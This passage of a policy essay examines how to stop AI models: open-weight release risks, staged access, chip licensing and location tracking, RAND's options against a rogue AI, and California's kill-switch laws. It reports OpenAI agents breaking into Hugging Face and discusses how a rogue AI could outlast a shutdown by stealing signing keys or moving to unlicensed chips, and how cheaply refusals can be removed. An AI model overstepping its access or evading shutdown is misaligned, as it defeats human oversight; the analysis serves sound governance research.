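In their framework of November 2026, Tse and colleagues propose stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones. They consider four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can absorb the harm. Where the model runs and who might misuse it are greater concerns for an open model because its developer can't close accounts or choose its users. An ability that is tolerable behind a provider's filters may therefore be too dangerous to publish. Society's capacity to absorb harm can change, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable later, for example if more companies that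 make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering.

### Tests age and the file stays

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that further training on documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more dangerous. For as long as copies of the file exist, other people can try larger training sets, better tools and training on documents like those. Better software around a model can also partly fix bad time management and clumsy use of tools without changing the weights.

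An attacker will often prefer a newer model to an improved old one, so the age of a test matters most if developers stop publishing better models. If they stop, perhaps because the models have become too dangerous, the older files will be the best available, and people will have more reason to improve them.

Judgements about the whole field also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below High in computer security. Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also applies to hacking, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between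 October 2026 and April 2027.

### How rarely developers report such tests

The same paper reviewed the safety documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report on what happens when someone tampers with the model. Six developers mentioned safer training data, at least briefly, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods of tracing copies. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but people deciding whether to use these models could not tell from the documentation.

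Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, was an exception in July 2026 with its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It published Inkling's weights first and held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organisations examined the models before release for risks including weapons, hacking, self-harm and sabotage by the model itself. The company also trained versions that comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offer.

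As Thinking Machines describes it, this test covered only the first part of OpenAI's attack, removing refusals, and not the training in a dangerous subject. The company gives no scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, wrote that the model's documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Still, Thinking Machines says that matching existing open models is not enough to justify a release, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

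Testing like OpenAI's is expensive, and a developer that finds a problem may have to give up a product. Hossain and colleagues' tampering benchmark should make basic tests cheaper. A law could also require developers to run and publish such tests before release. Developers could comply using existing methods, but a published test doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

### Opening a model in stages

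A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping a model on its servers forever and publishing it on the first day. Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step, and moving on only when the evidence supports it. Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers. Most models would stay open, the more dangerous ones would go only to verified researchers or into closed test environments, and some might never be released. Together, the two proposals give a developer these options:

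| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Look for weaknesses and repair them | Monitor use and cut anyone off |
| Hosted access for the public | Use the model normally | The same, and learn how people misuse it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data | Monitor the training and revoke access |
| Closed test environment | Experiment without holding the weights | Shut the environment down |
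| Download for verified researchers | Anything | Ask them to delete the file |
| Open weights | Anything | Publish a corrected version |

A developer loses the most control over a model when someone first downloads it, even if that happens before full publication. Özcan and colleagues liken verified access to the way medical databases such as UK Biobank let approved researchers study sensitive records. But LLaMA leaked despite a similar restriction. A closed test environment avoids this problem as long as it stays secure.

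Developers could also give users most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that this is slow, because the user's machine has to contact the server for every token, and that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that runs on encrypted inputs only they can prepare. Existing methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

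Tse and colleagues tie the form of access to test results. In their green zone, even versions with the safeguards removed pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or opens it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only option under the framework is to pass the problem on to hosting sites, users and governments. The developer therefore needs a test like OpenAI's before it can place a model in the green zone.

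Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.ai, which released its own GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to the framework, vetted security partners examined the model first, a wider group then got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. So at least one developer near the frontier has found staged release commercially acceptable.

How much the stages help depends on what people do during them. Open-source projects were already far behind in fixing the bugs Anthropic had reported to them, so giving defenders a few weeks of early access may mostly add to the backlog. A patient criminal can also behave well while the provider is watching, then misuse the model once the weights are released. Thinking Machines concedes that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping the process. Until a developer settles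 this, it may end up moving between stages by date rather than by evidence. Thinking Machines also sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends, though that is no reason to think the stage is a bad one.

The framework leaves out the danger of a model escaping human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. After the Hugging Face breach, that seems not cautious enough. OpenAI was eventually able to stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. Anyone trying to stop an agent that runs on published weights would first have to find the machine, and someone could always download another copy.

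### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about the weakness of safeguards comes from models they could download. For example, the work by Qi and colleagues on shallow refusals relied on measurements that a provider's interface rarely allows. Outsiders can also use downloaded weights to check a developer's claims, although they can't reproduce the model without the training data.

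The second argument is competition. A small company can build on a published model without paying to train one, and can adapt it to a language or profession that large providers neglect. Tse and colleagues add that this spreads power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models, and rely partly on figures for open-source software, which may not apply to models. But if thousands of products use the same few models, they share the same flaws, and each company has to install the correction itself.

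The third argument is independence from any single provider. A hospital with its own copy can keep patients' records on its own machines and carry on working if a provider raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order like the one that closed Fable 5. Hugging Face could investigate the July breach without depending on a provider because it had its own copy of GLM-5.2.

Staged release preserves some of these benefits better than others. Researchers can do much of their work through hosted fine-tuning or in a closed test environment, and small companies can build products on a hosted model, though its owner sets the terms. Neither arrangement makes the hospital independent, because the provider can still withdraw access. To be independent, the hospital would need its own copy, which would keep working after a shutdown order whether the order was mistaken or justified.

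## Chips that stop without a valid licence

The hospital's copy still needs a chip to run on, as does every stolen or altered copy. Some researchers therefore propose putting the fail-safe in the chip. Under a scheme called offline licensing, an AI chip can do only as much computation as an authority has approved in advance. When the chip has used up this allowance, it stops until its owner loads a new one.

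### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that could reach existing chips through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. His licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It works like this:

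1. The owner sends the regulator a list of its chips' identity numbers. Email would do, so the chips themselves never need an internet connection.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with a secret number called a private key. The firmware holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.
3. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity number and a serial number higher than any it has used before.
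4. It records the serial number permanently, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to calculate anything.

The allowance could also be a number of operations or memory transfers, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), and an expired chip could slow down instead of stopping. That would be a less disruptive safe state for a hospital, but someone with ten chips running at a tenth of their speed would still have the computing power of one chip at full speed.

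The licence works like the air pressure in Westinghouse's brake, which stops the train when the pressure is lost. If the regulator stops renewing the licence, the chip stops, wherever it is and whoever has it. But a dangerous model doesn't trigger the stop by itself. An official has to notice the danger and stop signing licences, so for that purpose licensing is a kill switch.

### How long a chip keeps running

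If a licence permits *N* operations and the chip performs *r* of them per second, the chip can run for

*t* = *N* / *r* seconds.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.75 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip, it would last about 6.6 days. A 30-day licence would need about 4.5 × 10^15 cycles. If chips had 30-day licences and the regulator stopped signing new ones today, every chip running at that speed would stop within 30 days. The average chip would stop after 15 days if renewal dates were evenly spread.

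The formula limits computation rather than time. An owner who halves the clock speed can make the licence last 60 days, but gets no extra computation. Switching the chip off doesn't save the allowance, because in Petrie's design the unused part is lost.

Stockpiling is a bigger problem. An owner who has saved 12 monthly licences can ignore the regulator for almost a year. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its earlier ones. But owners will want at least one spare to avoid interruptions, and an owner with one spare could ignore the regulator for up to 60 days.

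Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but cause more accidental stops. CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to recover from a faulty update. An owner with a spare monthly licence could keep running through a failure of that length at the regulator, but an owner who relied on daily licences could not. Petrie also warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. If each licence takes one bit, 60 bits would last five years with monthly licences but only two months with daily ones.

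A 30-day delay is acceptable for stopping a training run that takes months, but useless against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took a weekend.

### What an owner could do to the chip

Unlike a cloud customer, the owner has physical access to the chip. They might load old firmware that lacks the licence check, give many chips the same identity number or tamper with the wires that feed the meter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, already rejects unsigned or outdated firmware, according to the company's documentation. Petrie therefore estimated in 2024 that licensing could be added to new chips, and possibly to chips already sold, within about a year.

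But owners would have to install the update, and anyone with a smuggled H100 has good reason not to. Petrie proposes requiring installation as a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty, which would work on large companies. He accepts that firmware can't stop physical attacks, but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This is a fair defence if the aim is to stop someone from training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, but a person who wants to run one copy of an existing model may need to break the protection on only one chip.

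His later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), puts the check into the circuits of new chips. Thousands of small security blocks independently verify the licence and stop essential operations if it is missing. Each block also generates a random number that the licence must contain, so an old licence can't be reused. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

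*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes 40,000 transistors as a tight budget once each block must also resist attackers who time its calculations or disturb its voltage. The review rates the chances as better against companies that only want to avoid fees or reporting duties, since security features already in high-end chips could in principle stop them.

Adding licensing circuits to new chips does not affect chips already in use. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had these circuits, the older chips would make up a quarter of capacity after two years and an eighth after three. They would soon be poorly suited to training a leading model, but they could still run every model they run today.

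### Knowing where a chip is

Politicians have mostly been discussing location verification, which tells someone where a chip is but leaves it running. Offline licensing also differs from remote disabling, in which someone sends a stop command over a network. An owner can block that command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a chip under offline licensing stops when its allowance runs out, even if it is disconnected.

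The interest in chips' location comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites that figure in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that a chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and can be diverted at each step.

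The most promising technical check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* km from the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur can't get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, in less than about 17 milliseconds. The chip's holder can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the method as harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. IAPS also expects that it could work cheaply through software alone.

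Signals take detours through cables and routers, which limits the accuracy of location checks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's estimate of that accuracy as about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China.

CSET's researchers compared five kinds of check and found that only physical inspections and these timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise doesn't expect either method to end smuggling, but thinks they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

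Knowing a chip's location also does little to identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill covered the advanced chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would have given exporters 180 days to equip these chips with location verification and required them to report any that were diverted or tampered with. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* adds that stronger protections were to follow in a later phase, which might have left room for something like licensing.

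The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

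By November the bill would let companies track chips through facility inspections, their own attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the measure would instruct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. As of 4 December the chip-tracking bill was not law.

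The choice between the two matters because CSET's researchers found that inventory tools were not secure enough, so an exporter could comply by using a method that a competent smuggler can fool. If the Act passes, officials may learn that a chip has gone to China, but neither option will stop the chip from running there.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the American and Chinese governments have each accused it of being too helpful to the other. At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

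Nvidia answered within days, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber declares that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He points out that the chips are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, and compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also recalls the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and people distrusted it.

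Reber exempts software that customers use knowingly, such as tools for diagnosing faults. Nvidia later relied on software of that kind when it announced, on 30 November 2026, that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that government audits use its records. The tool estimates location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

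This is the largest recent deployment described here, but it tracks chips rather than licensing them. Smugglers won't install it, and it covers less than a quarter as many chips as they reportedly took to China in two years.

The announcement was less of a reversal than it looked. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and nothing was in writing, but the company's tool suggests that Foster is right. Technical infeasibility is therefore a weak objection to tracking. The tool has no bearing on Reber's objection to a kill switch, which is about whether anyone should have that power.

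### Which models need such a chip

A chip performs multiplications, and there is no obvious way to tell from the chip which model they belong to. Petrie's design is meant only to turn whole chips on or off. A regulator who wants to stop one model would therefore have to refuse licences to everyone who might be running it, or threaten to refuse them to companies that won't delete it. The threat could work well on a large host. A cloud company can also shut off a single customer's machines, an ability that California's SB 1047 would have required. But the threat wouldn't work on a hobbyist running the model on a gaming computer, which doesn't need a licence.

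How much hardware a model needs depends mainly on the memory that its weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 GB and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB. Uncompressed models usually use 16 bits per parameter, which makes both figures four times as high. The formula gives a minimum. For gpt-oss-120b it gives 58.5 GB, but the actual file is about 65 GB because some weights are stored with more bits. Any model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

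| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them | Would licensing data-centre chips affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | Two gaming cards with 24 GB each | Only if the holder prefers data-centre chips |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 65 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip, or a desktop computer with a lot of memory | Often, but the holder has alternatives |
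| A trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-centre chips | Usually |

Even the last row has exceptions, since someone can load a trillion-parameter model into a server's ordinary memory and run it slowly without AI chips. Licensing would still prevent them from serving thousands of users or running thousands of agents at once. It would therefore do more to prevent large-scale misuse, such as mass fraud, than to stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

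Smaller models also keep getting better. If next year's 70-billion-parameter model can do what today's largest models can, that ability moves from the bottom row of the table to the second. Regulators could then license gaming cards too, but they would be supervising millions of households, and the scheme would be much harder to justify.

Licensing works best before a model exists, because an unlicensed developer would need to break or smuggle chips in bulk to train one. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not affect a model copy running on a server in Ohio.

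### A signing key as a target

Reber's warning about a gift to hackers applies in part to licensing. A thief who stole the regulator's key could sign unlimited licences, which would defeat the scheme without making any chip behave oddly. An attacker who disabled the regulator's systems could stop every licensed chip within weeks.

To guard against stolen keys, Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. If six of nine must sign, a thief needs six keys, but any four regulators can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. A higher threshold makes forgery harder and a wrongful shutdown easier, so the right number depends on which risk people fear more.

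The same arrangement is the best reply to the worry that governments would abuse the power. The order against Fable 5 needed Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could read the letter and argue. With licensing, an official could close a data centre by not renewing its licence. If the signers came from several countries and the approval threshold were suitable, no government could approve or block licences alone. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree on the signers, though, and a key held only by Americans would confirm what China's regulator already suspects.

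CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip because checking a chip's location doesn't let anyone read what the chip is calculating. The group adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. This argument is sound for location tracking. A licence wouldn't reveal anyone's data either, but it would share the Clipper Chip's other weakness, a central key that many people would like to steal.

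Another concern is lost sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups fear buyers abroad will avoid American chips that come with tracking. Supporters answer that location checks would let companies sell more, because officials could allow exports to countries such as Malaysia without fearing that the chips would move on to China. Petrie similarly argues that licensing might open markets that are now closed, but the argument seems less convincing for licensing than for location checks. A buyer in Jakarta may not mind proving where a chip is, but will probably mind having to ask a foreign government every month for permission to keep using it.

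The regulator would also need staff. The US export bureau already has too few people to catch smugglers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Software could reduce the work by renewing most licences automatically, and it helps that a few large companies own most AI chips. But if nobody reviews the renewals, the scheme will mainly stop chips whose owners don't request renewal.

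### Stopping every computer

Without a mechanism in the chips, a government that wanted to stop every copy of a model would have to attack the infrastructure the copies depend on. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He doesn't estimate the financial cost of the options, but the damage he describes is enormous.

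The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses burn out electronics below. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But each explosion would produce close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may well be among the better-shielded buildings. The attack might therefore wreck the power grid but leave many servers intact. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

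Shutting down the internet would be less violent but not much easier. Twelve operators, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers that help computers turn domain names into numerical addresses. If all the servers stopped working, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, satellites and private lines. Payment systems, public safety and traffic control would suffer in the meantime. The copies of the AI would still be running on their own machines, and someone would have to track them down without using the internet.

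Vermeer finds it relatively more promising to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power, but he calls this approach highly speculative. A program capable enough to win might itself be hard to control. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to work reliably and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better when someone knows where the targets are.

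Vermeer lists hardware-based options among subjects for further study. Licensing would be far more selective than a nuclear pulse, because regulators could keep signing licences for hospitals and power companies while refusing everyone else. But the mechanism would have to be in most of the world's AI chips years before the emergency. With monthly licences, the AI would also have up to 30 days to steal a signing key or move to older chips that don't need a licence.

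## California's shutdown requirement, from SB 1047 to 2026

Even without special chips, a legislature can require developers to be able to stop their own models. California legislators passed such a requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then asked for something similar two years later. The requirement's wording changed several times along the way, mostly in which copies of a model the developer had to be able to stop.

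### What "full shutdown" meant

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before a developer began to train one, it had to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown had three parts:

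1. halting any training run for such a model;
2. switching off the model itself, if it was "controlled by a developer";
3. switching off every derivative under the developer's control.

The developer also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would use this power, and publish the document with any trade secrets removed. When shutting a model down, it had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure, which shows the legislators knew that a shutdown is not always safe.

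This was a kill switch that the developer normally controlled. Under the June version of the bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### How other people's copies dropped out

The February draft had described a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person". It was unclear who that meant. If it meant anyone who had downloaded the model, a developer could have complied only by building a working off switch into every download, and nobody knows how to make one that the holder can't remove.

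By June the requirement was narrower. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises it as covering training, "a covered model" and the derivatives a developer controlled. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a download on a stranger's laptop was already outside the duty. A critic could still argue, weakly, that "a covered model" meant the model wherever it was running, because the limit on control applied only to derivatives. By the end of August, legislators had applied that limit to covered models too, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

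The August definition closed another gap by requiring "all" three items to be stopped, rather than "any" of them. Under the June wording, a developer that could halt training but not its public service might have claimed to comply.

The final bill did not define "controlled", which would have made some cases hard to settle. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service, but its contract presumably gave it enough authority for the model to count as controlled. It is less clear whether a copy installed on a customer's own servers would have counted. A prosecutor might even have argued that Meta controls every copy of Llama, because the licence lets Meta demand deletion. Stolen weights clearly would not have counted. The developer would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General, but not to shut down the stolen copy.

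Fine-tuning could also make someone else responsible for shutdown. Under the August text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed its own means of shutting it down. Removing a model's refusals can cost about $50, so a hobbyist who did it would have had no shutdown duty. The original developer would have had no such duty for the hobbyist's copy either.

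A different part of the bill covered such copies. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's tests had to account for what people could do by modifying the model, including removing its safeguards. These clauses applied even to derivatives outside the developer's control. This was the more important part of SB 1047 for open weights, because it applied while the developer could still decide not to publish them.

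### The duty on computing clusters

The bill also put duties on companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by fast data-centre networking, that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip manages about 10^15 at the precision commonly used for training, so this is roughly 100,000 of them. Running at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 operations of a covered model in

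10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical speed and take longer.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the June text, the operator had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using for the training.

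This gave the state a second party to turn to if a developer refused to stop or was a foreign company renting machines in the United States. A cloud company can cut a customer off without understanding the model. But the threshold was far too high for the duty to affect ordinary use of a downloaded model. Someone who rents one server to run gpt-oss uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a covered model, so the cloud company would have had no duty to check on them or be ready to stop them. A lower threshold would have covered more copies, but also thousands of ordinary businesses.

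### The fear of a built-in switch

Many open-source developers believed that SB 1047 would force companies to build a kill switch into the models they published. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that people would be much more hesitant to build on a downloaded program if they feared that someone could delete it. A start-up that had spent a year adapting an open model would have good reason to worry about losing it.

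The Assembly committee had already answered the objection in June. It wrote that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control", and that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The committee was right about the text, and the final wording left little room for dispute. The critics' fear was still understandable, given the wording of the February draft. The bill could also have hurt open-source developers without requiring a kill switch, because its clause on unreasonable risk might have led a developer not to publish weights.

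The committee's reassurance also showed how little the shutdown clause could do about the danger the committee took most seriously. The committee presented the bill as a framework for overseeing systems that might escape human control and cause human extinction, but once a model has copied itself to somebody else's computers, its developer no longer controls it in any useful sense. The clause would have helped with a model that misbehaved on the developer's own servers, and perhaps with an escape that the developer caught early.

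### The veto, and a law without a switch

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, he considered it too stringent and restrictive. In his veto message, he also argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of these objections was specifically about the shutdown clause.

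The point about false security is a fair criticism of any threshold based on cost, and it applies even more to open-weight models, since the best small ones keep improving. But it supports covering more models, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill was too strict.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown duty. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report on their models. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can check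 that evidence and use it to write better rules.

Newsom had worried about smaller models. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but leave them to future legislation. A developer that loses control of a model may have to tell the state, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to have prepared a way to stop the model.

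### The kill switch returns

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom also changed his position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations, some of which had been in the bill he vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

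State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to the law. One was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order is more cautious than the announcement from Governor Newsom's office, which said he was acting to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". The order doesn't define "kill switch" or mention open weights or copies outside a developer's control.

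Continuing verification would improve on SB 1047's requirement of a shutdown capability and a written plan. A company can wrongly believe that it can stop a model, as OpenAI did in July when it overlooked a saved version for ten days. But California has only just created its system for approving independent verifiers, and the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for them, so a verified shutdown switch is unlikely to exist before the second half of that year.

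The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down "their models" if needed, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown. They would also have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

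A drill would be a useful demonstration. The verifier could choose a model without warning, have the developer stop it, and measure the time until the last server stops responding. It could then search for saved versions and internal test copies missing from the developer's list. To limit disruption to customers, the developer could run most of the drill on part of its service. A drill that covered only the public version would be much less useful, because the models with the fewest safeguards are often those a company runs internally.

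The drill would also need an examiner willing to fail the company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. The report recommends that California license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies.

### When the state gives the order

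Under SB 1047 in 2024, the Attorney General would have had to go to court, whereas state officials could now order a shutdown themselves. Lost Coast Outpost describes the new power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Such an order would be faster than a lawsuit, but the dispute over Fable 5 showed how much it matters who decides there is an emergency and on what evidence. Rozenshtein's demand for settled standards and a defined process applies equally to California and the federal government.

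A company that has refused to act might also refuse the order. The state could then try to cut the power to the company's machines, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither state nor federal officials could lawfully do so quickly. Someone would first have to find the right machines, and on-site backup power could then keep them running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper considers the courts the realistic route to a forced shutdown. It criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how anyone would do it. SB 1047's duty on cluster operators partly addressed this problem, since a cloud company can switch off a customer's machines without cutting power from the grid.

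California can pressure many of the leading AI companies. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. Few of these would openly defy an official order, so the power may work mainly by making them act before officials have to use it. But Moonshot and Z.ai are in China, and their open-weight models run on computers all over the world.

### Whose models are "their models"?

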